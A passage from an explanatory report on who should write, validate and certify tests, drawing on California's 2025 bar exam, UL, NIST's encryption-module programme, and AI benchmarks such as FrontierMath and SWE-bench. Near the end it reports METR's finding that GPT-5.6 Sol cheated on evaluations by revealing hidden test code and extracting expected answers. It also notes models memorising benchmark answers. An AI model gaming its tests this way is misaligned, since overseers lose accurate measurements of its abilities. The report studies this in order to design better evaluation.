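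The failed delivery also explains why the pass mark fell so far. Panels like those that advise on the medical exam had suggested a total of 647 points. Their standard for the written half would have passed fewer than 2 per cent of candidates. ACS recommended 560, which would roughly reproduce the pass rates of earlier years. The Committee of Bar Examiners lowered this to 534 to compensate for the disruption, and the court approved the lower mark.

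ACS estimated that about 36 per cent of candidates would have passed without remedies, close to the 34 per cent who passed in February 2024. Sixty-five per cent passed with the lower pass mark, estimated scores for missing answers and two later changes to the grading of written work. Some of the additional people who passed were competent candidates whose computers had crashed, and others would probably have failed a normal exam. The size of each group is unknown because ACS found no reliable way to sort candidates by how badly the disruption had affected them.

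The harm from the questions was smaller and is harder to measure. Candidates spent time on 29 questions that did not count, but the NCBE's exam also has 25 such questions. The 19 flagged questions that did count may have changed some results near the pass mark, although many of the people who would have failed because of them probably passed thanks to the lower mark. Neither the petition nor the audit estimates how many candidates passed or failed because of a faulty question.

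### What an independent validator would have caught

Replacing ACS with another firm might have changed little, because the existing reviewers had no stake in ACS's questions and still missed many faults. The panels had found problems in only 17 of the 29 questions later dropped. The legal expert had seen 25 of those 29 in his first review and approved them all after editing.

He was also the only expert for all seven subjects, whereas the NCBE employs two for each. In a final check of all 200 questions twelve days before the exam, he found six that might be legally wrong and 60 that needed small corrections. By then the State Bar had printed the materials and uploaded the questions, so it corrected none of them. All six doubtful questions came from Kaplan or the first-year bank. Statistical analysis, rather than a lawyer's review, revealed the worst faults in ACS's questions.

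An examiner has to try questions on real candidates to find such faults before they affect anyone's score. The NCBE does this with every question. The State Bar tried out 49 in November 2024 and put the best 35 on the exam, leaving 165 untested. Trials don't replace legal review, because two of the questions that did well in November were among the six that the expert later doubted.

An independent validator could have helped most by warning early. The State Bar had until 1 November to order the NCBE's questions and return to an in-person exam, but it held its trial a week after that deadline. A validator that reported to the court could have warned in October that most of the questions would go untested. ACS was badly placed to give that warning, because it would have been criticising a plan that included its own questions. After the exam, an independent validator could also have decided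 which of the flagged questions to keep, which would at least have removed the suspicion of favouritism.

It is also unclear why ACS's questions performed worse. The gap between 45 and 16 per cent is too large to be chance, and the crashes probably affected questions from every source alike. But ACS differed from Kaplan in several ways at once: it used ChatGPT, its writers were not lawyers, it worked in a hurry, and it covered the topics that others had left out. Nearly half of its questions were on criminal law and procedure. An independent validator might have found the faults without knowing which of these differences caused them. A comparison with the national exam is also impossible because the NCBE doesn't publish statistics on its questions.

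### Two kinds of separation

Certification is separate from authorship when the body that admits candidates does not write the exam, as was the case in California. The state's Supreme Court wrote no questions, had no stake in ACS's work, and had the final say on the pass mark and on who could practise law.

Separating validation from authorship means that someone other than the author checks whether the exam works. California did this only in part. The court was independent, but it could not make up for the missing separation because it relied on the State Bar's petition, which relied on ACS's analysis. The court could not have detected a faulty exam from the pass rate either, because ACS had based its recommended pass mark on the pass rates of earlier years.

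On 2 May 2025 the court approved the scores. It noted the State Bar's evidence that the exam had enough reliable questions but said it "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions", according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). By then, rejecting the analysis would have left about 4,000 people without results.

The organisation that writes a test can sometimes validate it too. The NCBE writes its questions and is responsible for checking them, as the National Board of Medical Examiners does in medicine. But the NCBE brings in outside experts for each subject, tries out every question and spends years on the work. California's experience suggests that these safeguards matter at least as much as who employs the checker.

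### What California changed

The court ordered the State Bar to return to the NCBE's multiple-choice questions for the July 2025 exam, which candidates took in person. On 28 May 2025 the court proposed giving the Committee of Bar Examiners more formal power over the exam's development and grading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over 200 More California Bar Takers to Pass After New Adjustment*. The committee approved a plan to recruit three legal experts for each subject. Staff now need the board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft questions.

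The California State Auditor recommended that the State Bar divide the writing, validation and scoring of questions among different contractors, with independent review and formal oversight of any contractor that holds several roles. The State Bar agreed to do so if it writes its own exam again.

In July 2026 the court adopted the NCBE's new national exam as the main exam, starting in July 2028. The State Bar is also developing a section on California law, which candidates will take no earlier than July 2029, according to the State Bar of California's *Notice of Bar Exam to Be Administered Beginning July 2028*. The State Bar will again have to decide who writes and who checks the questions for that section, but not for the main exam.

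## UL and the US cryptographic module programme

California's auditor wants separate contractors to write, validate and score any future bar exam questions. Two other American schemes have run for decades with less separation. UL, once called Underwriters Laboratories, wrote safety standards for products from fire doors to microwave ovens and also certified products against them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issues the security standard for encryption products and decides, with a Canadian partner, which products meet it. The long life of both schemes challenges the view that a test author should never certify.

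### A laboratory for insurers

In 1893 insurers in New England sent William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to Chicago to study the hazards of electric lighting, according to UL Solutions' *A Century of Trust*. The next year he set up a laboratory in a small room at a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment. He signed his first test report, on non-combustible insulation, on 24 March 1894. According to the history published by UL Standards & Engagement, the part of UL that now writes its standards, the laboratory later became the Electrical Bureau of the National Board of Fire Underwriters.

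Merrill's laboratory tested products for nine years before it published a standard. UL Research Institutes' *129 Years* dates the first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, to 1903, and counts more than 1,700 since. This order of events helps explain why one organisation both tested products and wrote standards. The engineers who had watched products burn knew best how they failed, and manufacturers could learn from a written standard what a product would have to withstand before they submitted it.

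The insurers who backed UL also had good reason to want strict certificates, because they would have to pay if UL passed a dangerous product and a building burned down. This protection weakened as manufacturers became UL's paying customers, but other protections had developed by then.

One of them is that UL's engineers develop its standards with industry and government, according to the trade publication IAEI Magazine. Standards bodies call this a consensus process, meaning that the main groups a standard affects must broadly agree to it. A manufacturer that suspects UL of writing a requirement to suit its own laboratory can object before the requirement takes effect.

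### Rival certifiers

The other protection is competition. In 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplace safety, created a programme to recognise private laboratories that certify electrical and other products, according to Eurofins' *NRTL Standards*. This recognition is designation in the sense used earlier. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular test standards, and each laboratory puts its own mark on the products it certifies. Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) counted 19 recognised companies, including Intertek.

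A manufacturer can therefore have its product certified to a UL standard without hiring UL. Writing the test gives UL influence and some revenue, but not control over who passes. Intertek can certify a new product, whereas the rival to medicine's specialty boards only renews existing certificates.

Rival laboratories also make it harder for an author to hide a flaw in its own test, because engineers with no stake in the wording will run into its ambiguities when they apply it to similar products, and can complain about them. But competition lets manufacturers look for the most lenient laboratory. OSHA tries to limit this by auditing the laboratories and making them reapply every five years.

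Federal rules also require a recognised laboratory to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose products it tests, but OSHA is more flexible in practice. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, a notice about one laboratory's renewal, OSHA provisionally found that the laboratory failed this requirement. The agency added that its policy allows a laboratory to keep its recognition even if it is not free of commercial and financial pressures.

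### How UL divided itself

UL moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company in 2012, and in 2022 it gave its three organisations their present names. ANSI's *UL Enterprise Rebrands its Three Organizations* (2022) describes UL Standards & Engagement as a nonprofit that develops standards, UL Research Institutes as a nonprofit that studies safety risks, and UL Solutions as the commercial business.

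The stated reason for the new names was clarity, rather than independence. According to UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* (2022), the brands "reflect and clarify the unique role" of each organisation. The same man chaired the boards of UL Research Institutes and UL Solutions at the time. When UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares and kept control of the company. UL Standards & Engagement therefore writes the standards and no longer certifies products itself, but it still gains when UL Solutions does well.

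The rivals are therefore a more important protection than the separation. They existed for more than twenty years before UL separated its testing business, and they would still limit UL's power if it reversed that separation.

There are so many laboratories that a backlog at one does not hold up every manufacturer. The delay comes before testing, when a committee has to agree on a standard for a new kind of product. UL could test insulation within a year of Merrill's arrival in Chicago, but it took nine more years to publish its first standard.

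### How an encryption product gets its certificate

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Apple's operating systems, some police radios and some postage meters contain one. Before 1995, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself, with no common requirements. That year, NIST and what is now the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information, and Canada recommends that its departments do the same.

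NIST issues the standard, FIPS 140-3, but wrote only part of it. The main requirements and test methods come from two international standards maintained by a committee of the International Organization for Standardization. They cover 11 areas at four levels of security and specify, for each requirement, what evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. NIST can add, change or delete these test instructions after publishing a draft for comment. It also issues interpretations of the standard, which it last updated on 20 November 2026. Because an interpretation can decide whether a module passes, NIST's power over the test is greater than its share of the text.

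The vendor hires a private laboratory to run the tests. The laboratory must be accredited by another NIST programme, so NIST also has a role in designating laboratories. When testing is complete, the laboratory sends NIST its report and a signed letter recommending validation. Government reviewers check the report, send questions to the laboratory, and issue the certificate once they are satisfied.

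NIST publishes the modules it is working on in its *Modules In Process List*. The table sorts the 174 modules listed on 24 November 2026 by stage, using the definitions in NIST's *Modules In Process*. Vendors had kept another eight off the public list.

| Stage | Who must act | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of NIST's fee | NIST's billing staff and the laboratory | 2 |
| Fixing problems from a first quick check | Laboratory | 15 |
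| Waiting for a reviewer to start | NIST and Canada | 12 |
| Review | NIST and Canada | 72 |
| Answering reviewers' comments | Laboratory | 50 |
| Checking those answers | NIST and Canada | 20 |
| Final check | Both sides | 3 |

Government reviewers had to act next on 104 modules, and the laboratories on 65. Faster government review would therefore not remove the whole delay, because many reports need more work when they arrive.

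The laboratories work under an issuer-pays arrangement, but they can only recommend a pass. The same government reviewers decide on every report, and a vendor that dislikes their decision cannot go to another validator. NIST charges fees to recover its costs. According to French and Cawthra, around 2017 the fees paid for two contracted reviewers and some automation. NIST has no shareholders or competitors, so it gains little from passing a weak module.

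### How long the certificate takes

Without competitors, everyone also has to wait in one queue. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in recent years testing and validation could take up to two years, while vendors now release software modules every few weeks or months. It attributes the delays to staff shortages, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation.

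The queue was at its worst after the move to FIPS 140-3. NIST began accepting modules for review under the new standard in 2022 and had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded by offering interim certificates, which last two years instead of five and are based on a less rigorous review. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the testing laboratory atsec, reported later in 2024 that the queue had much improved.

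The improvement was short-lived. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, told a conference in October that the interim certificates had not shortened the process much. He counted 236 modules on the list and seven validations in August and September, and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. At that pace, NIST would have needed more than five years to clear the list. A government shutdown then sent home the staff who process fees. The reviewers could stay at work, but no module reaches them until NIST has received the fee for it.

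The list shrank from 295 modules on 28 June 2026 to 182 on 24 November, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs, a project that saves daily copies of the list. The wait for a reviewer has almost disappeared. Of the 12 modules still waiting, eight had been in that stage for less than a month. The other four, all from the chip maker SK hynix, had been there for 11 to 15 months.

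Lawlor had reported a plan to clear the queue with narrower, faster reviews of some simpler modules. If that is the main reason for the fall, NIST has gained speed partly by reducing scrutiny. The lists alone are not enough to tell, because a module also leaves them when its vendor gives up.

The queue has shortened, but it is less clear that modules get certificates sooner. An Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the list before it reached the final check in June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It waited 329 of those days for a reviewer to start, and the review and exchange of comments took the other 48. The software company SafeLogic submitted a newer module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later it had been reviewed but had no certificate, because the reviewers were still checking the laboratory's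 answers.

These figures leave out the preparation and laboratory testing that come first. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. That estimate assumes a queue of nearly two years, so the process is probably quicker now.

### When a validated module changes

A certificate covers the version that the laboratory tested. NIST's 2024 manual sets out a dozen types of submission, most of them for modules that already have a certificate. A vendor that only sells the module under a new name, or makes a change that doesn't affect security, goes through a simpler process than one that alters a security function. Fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities have a separate process. NIST handles larger updates together with new modules.

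Urgent repairs are awkward because once the vendor fixes a security flaw, the fixed version is no longer the one on the certificate. Until NIST approves the change, a customer that must use validated modules has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer version without a certificate. The separate route shortens this period but does not remove it.

Vendors that update often can have several submissions in progress at once. On 24 November NIST's list had four entries for BoringCrypto, Google's encryption library. One was waiting for review, two had been waiting since June and July for the laboratory to answer comments, and reviewers were checking the answers on the fourth.

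Vendors cope mainly by keeping the module small. A phone maker can change almost everything else in its operating system without touching the part that encrypts data, so the certificate stays valid through most updates. The scheme works as well as it does because the module NIST certifies changes more slowly than the products that contain it.

A certificate can also lapse even if the module has not changed. Federal agencies could rely on certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, only until 21 September 2026. NIST can therefore make everyone take a new test. Critics of the specialty boards object to a similar power, though NIST has much less to gain from using it.

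### Which protections could work for AI models

Open committees could write requirements for AI models, because a requirement can outlast many models. They could not write the test questions openly, because developers can train models on published questions. UL's fire test is also published, but a door built to pass it does at least resist fire. An AI scheme would need a public committee to decide what to measure and how to set the pass mark, and a smaller group to write the questions in secret. Outsiders could challenge the rules but would have to take the quality of the questions largely on trust.

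Rival certifiers are also possible if the test's author shares its secret questions with them, though each additional certifier makes a leak more likely. Few organisations can test frontier models today, so there might also be only two or three certifiers competing for work from the same few developers. The body that designates certifiers could occasionally send the same model to two of them and compare the results, which would expose a lenient certifier without relying on customers to complain.

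A public validator would have no commercial reason to pass a model, but it would need far more staff than NIST has had. If a developer replaced its model every four months, a certificate that took as long as the Amazon module's would arrive after the third replacement. Most of that module's delay came from waiting for staff, and more money can shorten that wait. The review itself took 48 days, which would fit within the model's life but take up more than a third of it, and the laboratory would have to finish its testing first.

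NIST's change rules would be harder to copy. An engineer who alters one function in an encryption module can usually work out which others depend on it, and the laboratory can repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a language model can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so a certifier would have to repeat the whole test after almost every update. That is practical only if a computer can run and score most of the test. NIST already automates its tests of encryption algorithms, where each test has a known correct answer. For whole modules, Celi and colleagues are automating the checks on submissions but still expect a person to confirm that each one makes sense, for example that nobody has submitted a network switch as software.

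A certifier could also copy the vendors and draw the boundary around something that changes slowly, such as the software that checks who may use an unfiltered model. That certificate could remain valid through several new models, but it would not cover what the latest model can do once someone has access to it. A certifier would still have to test that for each new model.

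## FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

UL and NIST write requirements for other organisations' products. In AI, a company sometimes helps create a test that its own models take. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also curated SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard test of programming ability for about a year and a half. Neither benchmark is a certification, but developers and journalists cite the scores as evidence of what models can do.

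### What OpenAI paid for and could see

The research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it so that models could not have been trained on them. A computer can check each answer. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

Epoch revealed on 20 December that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath, just as OpenAI was using the benchmark to show off its new model, o3. A month later, a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about the funding, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Epoch then gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

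OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the statements and solutions of 250, and would receive only the statements of the other 50, which formed a holdout set. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published the account, so it could not yet have used the set to check the December score. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

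The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only in time for the launch of o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch acknowledges that it should have told them more systematically. It has promised to publish information about industry funding and data access, and to give it to future contributors before they start work. These changes deal only with disclosure, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

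OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems, and it denied using them to guide the development of o3. Even a developer that keeps such a promise benefits from access, because it can run the test as often as it likes and keep whichever training method scores better, while its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. The holdout set gives only partial protection, because a developer that has the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them.

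### Why o3 scored 25 per cent and then 10

In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own results for the released model, which showed it solving about 10 per cent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 has several possible innocent explanations. OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, and the version that scored higher had more computing power than the released product. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI described the released model as "tuned for speed". On its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch says that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and check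 its work. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10 per cent on 290 problems means o3 solved 29, and even if all 29 came from the earlier set, it would have solved only 16 per cent of that set. Most of the difference therefore probably came from the version of the model and the way each organisation ran it. Memorisation is a poor explanation, because a released model that had memorised the answers would have done well in Epoch's run too.

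The results for a smaller model, o3-mini, are harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32 per cent with Epoch's 11 per cent. OpenAI also reported more than 28 per cent on the hardest problems, almost as high as its overall score, while Epoch found that the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the others. Memorisation could explain why OpenAI's scores varied less with difficulty, but so could a scaffold that helps most with hard problems. Epoch said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

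A cleaner check would be to run one model with the same settings on the holdout set and on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure for o3 but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. With fifty problems in the holdout set, this comparison would detect only a large effect. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

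Even if OpenAI and Epoch both reported their results honestly, the gap between their scores would matter for certification. With a pass mark of 20 per cent, o3 would have passed in OpenAI's run and failed in Epoch's.

Epoch has also shared the running of the test with developers. It graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had conducted, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and recommended a limit on the length of the model's answers, but Epoch kept the right to publish any result. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, partly because eight of its 48 attempts ran into technical errors.

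### Errors in 42 per cent of the problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrects 135 problems and leaves out another 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

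The errors may have made models look weaker than they were. Epoch had earlier estimated that the models it had tried would together solve less than 70 per cent of FrontierMath, given many attempts. Some of the problems that seemed too hard for them may have had wrong answers in the answer key.

Corrections can also raise suspicion, and a test author will always have to explain one that benefits its sponsor. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two points. One had a faulty grader and the other a faulty statement. The only models it then credited with solving either problem were OpenAI's. Epoch had followed a reasonable procedure, giving every model that scored above 10 per cent on Tier 4 another try at the misstated problem.

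After the June corrections, Anthropic took the lead over OpenAI, the benchmark's sponsor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on Tier 4, about 13 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's access therefore did not give it a decisive advantage, though it may have helped a little.

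Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4. By 12 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). A saturated test can no longer show which of the best models is better.

Epoch has since released a test that has no answer key for a sponsor to see. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Somebody still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, and most of what regulators care about, such as medical advice, would be hard to test this way.

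### How OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified and then abandoned it

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task comes from a real problem that programmers had fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else.

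Many of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. It published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had thus chosen the tasks that would be used to test its own models, although rivals could inspect every task.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limits or faults in the tasks explained the slow progress. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

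The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a model that fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that wasn't in the task description. For example, one original fix solved three problems, but the task described only one of them. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

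These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. In total, 82 tasks were faulty, or about 16 per cent of the full test. If all the others were sound, a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would score 84 per cent, only three points above the best model's score.

The audit could not measure the overall error rate because it started with tasks that o3 had failed and excluded the 362 that o3 usually passed. Tests that accept wrong solutions would most likely be among those 362.

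OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description did not clearly ask for, and roughly identified the later version of the software that included it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions word for word, and Google's did so from little more than a task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

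This evidence is more believable because it counted against OpenAI's own model as well as its rivals'. The timing is still a problem, since a company has a reason to discredit a test once it has fallen behind and to keep quiet while it leads. Outsiders could repeat the audit because the tasks are public, which they could not do with FrontierMath.

### The replacement was faulty too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Five months later it audited that test as well and retracted the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

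An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times before a researcher decided whether it was broken, and 200 were. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. The true number could be higher because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

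The best models' pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the whole test. Some had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix would pass. In others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer in training, so a high score on a faulty test can be as misleading as a low one.

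| Test | Problems | What the reviewers examined | Faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | The full benchmark | 147 (42% of the test) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 82 (16% of the test) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | 200 to 249 (27% to 34% of the test) |

These rates don't show which test was best, because the reviewers looked in different places and defined faults differently. Experts had checked the first two tests before release, yet both still had enough errors to change a pass into a fail. OpenAI argues that such errors are now easier to find because AI models can examine tasks in much greater depth. Developers often have the strongest models first, so an independent checker without access to them would be at a disadvantage.

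### Test makers that also sell training data

Some private companies write secret tests for models and also sell data for training them. Scale AI is the best-known example. Its SEAL leaderboards rank models from its own customers, including OpenAI and Cohere. Bansal and Maini's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that such a company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients, and that its rankings could favour them even if everyone acts in good faith. The people who write training answers develop preferences about what a good answer looks like. If they then judge the models, they will tend to prefer the one trained on their answers.

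Bansal and Maini tested this idea by simulating two data companies, with GPT-4o playing the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of the other. Each answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained Model A on GPT-4o's answers and Model B on Claude's, then gave both models 805 new requests. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response was better.

GPT-4o preferred Model A in 50.7 per cent of cases, but Claude did so in only 39.1 per cent. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, GPT-4o put the two models seven points apart and Claude put them 81 points apart. Model B may have been better, but at least one judge must have been wrong about the size of the difference. The experiment can't be used to estimate how large the bias would be in a real company, because language models are known to favour their own style and human annotators vary more. It shows how a conflict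 of interest can affect a ranking even if nobody leaks a question.

Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their business with developers, and point to the barriers that financial firms put between departments. A statement would help readers interpret a score but would not make the judges less biased. Using different people to write training data and to judge models would address the bias more directly.

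A test maker can also favour some developers through its rules on repeated attempts. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers, reportedly let Meta try 27 versions of Llama 4 and publish only the strongest. With that many attempts, part of the winning version's lead may have been luck.

### Secret questions and a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose that benchmarks keep their content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private but publish their design, which states what the test should measure and gives evidence that it does so. They base the proposal on the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

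Test questions are harder to keep secret from AI developers than from students. Whoever tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the developer every question, and the developer could store them. To protect its problems, Epoch ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another provider. That provider's service failed so often that Epoch had to limit the test to a random sample of 100 problems.

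Truong and colleagues also draw on economic theory. If a developer doesn't know how much each ability counts towards the score, it may have to improve all of them instead of training for one. But they acknowledge that this result depends on assumptions about what each side knows and about whether developers respond by gaming the test or improving their models. Supporters of full openness object that hidden questions reduce outside scrutiny and favour anyone with special access. They would rather publish everything and keep adding new questions.

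FrontierMath partly supports that objection. Its questions were private, but one of the tested companies could see most of them. Few outsiders could find the errors because the questions were secret, and the corrected version came about 19 months after the announcement. SWE-bench Verified was public, yet 18 months passed before OpenAI published its audit. Both secret and public tests need someone whose job is to look for errors. For a secret test, that person needs full access to the questions and should work for neither the author nor a company being tested. Epoch could not appoint such a checker for the questions OpenAI owned without OpenAI's permission.

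Truong and colleagues would also hide scoring thresholds. This might suit a leaderboard, but a certificate needs a public pass mark so that developers know what standard a failed model missed and the public knows what a pass means. Publishing the pass mark doesn't reveal any answers.

### What a certificate would need

The test's author, or a body that no developer controls, would have to own the questions. Otherwise, a developer whose model is being tested could decide which certifiers and auditors may see them. Developers could still contribute money, as long as they received no questions in return and could not delay disclosure.

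The certifier would then have to keep the test's settings stable. In November 2025, Epoch made its limit on how much text a model may process ten times higher because models kept reaching the old one. That was sensible for a research benchmark, and Epoch re-ran a selection of strong recent models. A certifier that made the same change would have to decide whether certificates issued under the old limit were still valid.

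It would also need to know the error rate before using the test, and whether the errors raise or lower the score. Suppose a law bars the release of any model that can complete more than half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model can complete 65 per cent of them, but 30 per cent of the tasks have tests that reject every correct solution. The model would score about 46 per cent, and the developer could release it. On a test of medical skill, the same errors could keep a good product off the market.

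Some errors will survive any review, so the scheme needs a rule for correcting them. Epoch could fix a faulty question and adjust the scores on its website, but a certifier would have to recalculate every result that depended on that question and perhaps withdraw some certificates.

Saturation would matter less for a certification test than it does for a leaderboard. A driving test remains useful when most candidates pass, because its purpose is to keep out the few who can't drive. A test of medical safety could work the same way if its questions stayed secret and covered the right risks. But somebody would first have to show that models above the pass mark cause less harm in practice. A score on research mathematics or a count of repaired Python programs doesn't provide that evidence.

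## METR, the UK AI Security Institute and ARC Prize

Epoch AI writes FrontierMath, runs it and publishes the scores, but leaves others to decide what to permit based on them. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and ARC Prize similarly write and run tests but don't issue certificates, though their reasons differ. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. ARC Prize, also a nonprofit, runs benchmarks made of puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for models.

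### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. The two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says both sides understood that these staff would look only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions or tone in response to their review.

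METR's reservation concerns the terms of this evaluation and is not a refusal to certify models in general. METR sees an advantage in working out how to evaluate models before taking on a formal oversight role.

The June report also contains a judgement that looks much like a certificate, because it compares a named model with a stated threshold. METR concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and does not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. In an earlier report with the same warning, METR called another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. But OpenAI wrote the "Critical" threshold and was free to release GPT-5.6 Sol whatever METR concluded.

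METR's main measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR records how often the model succeeds at each task and fits a curve, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

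GPT-5.6 Sol made this hard to calculate because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

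### How a 40-hour limit would treat the model

Suppose a regulator bars the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the cheating:

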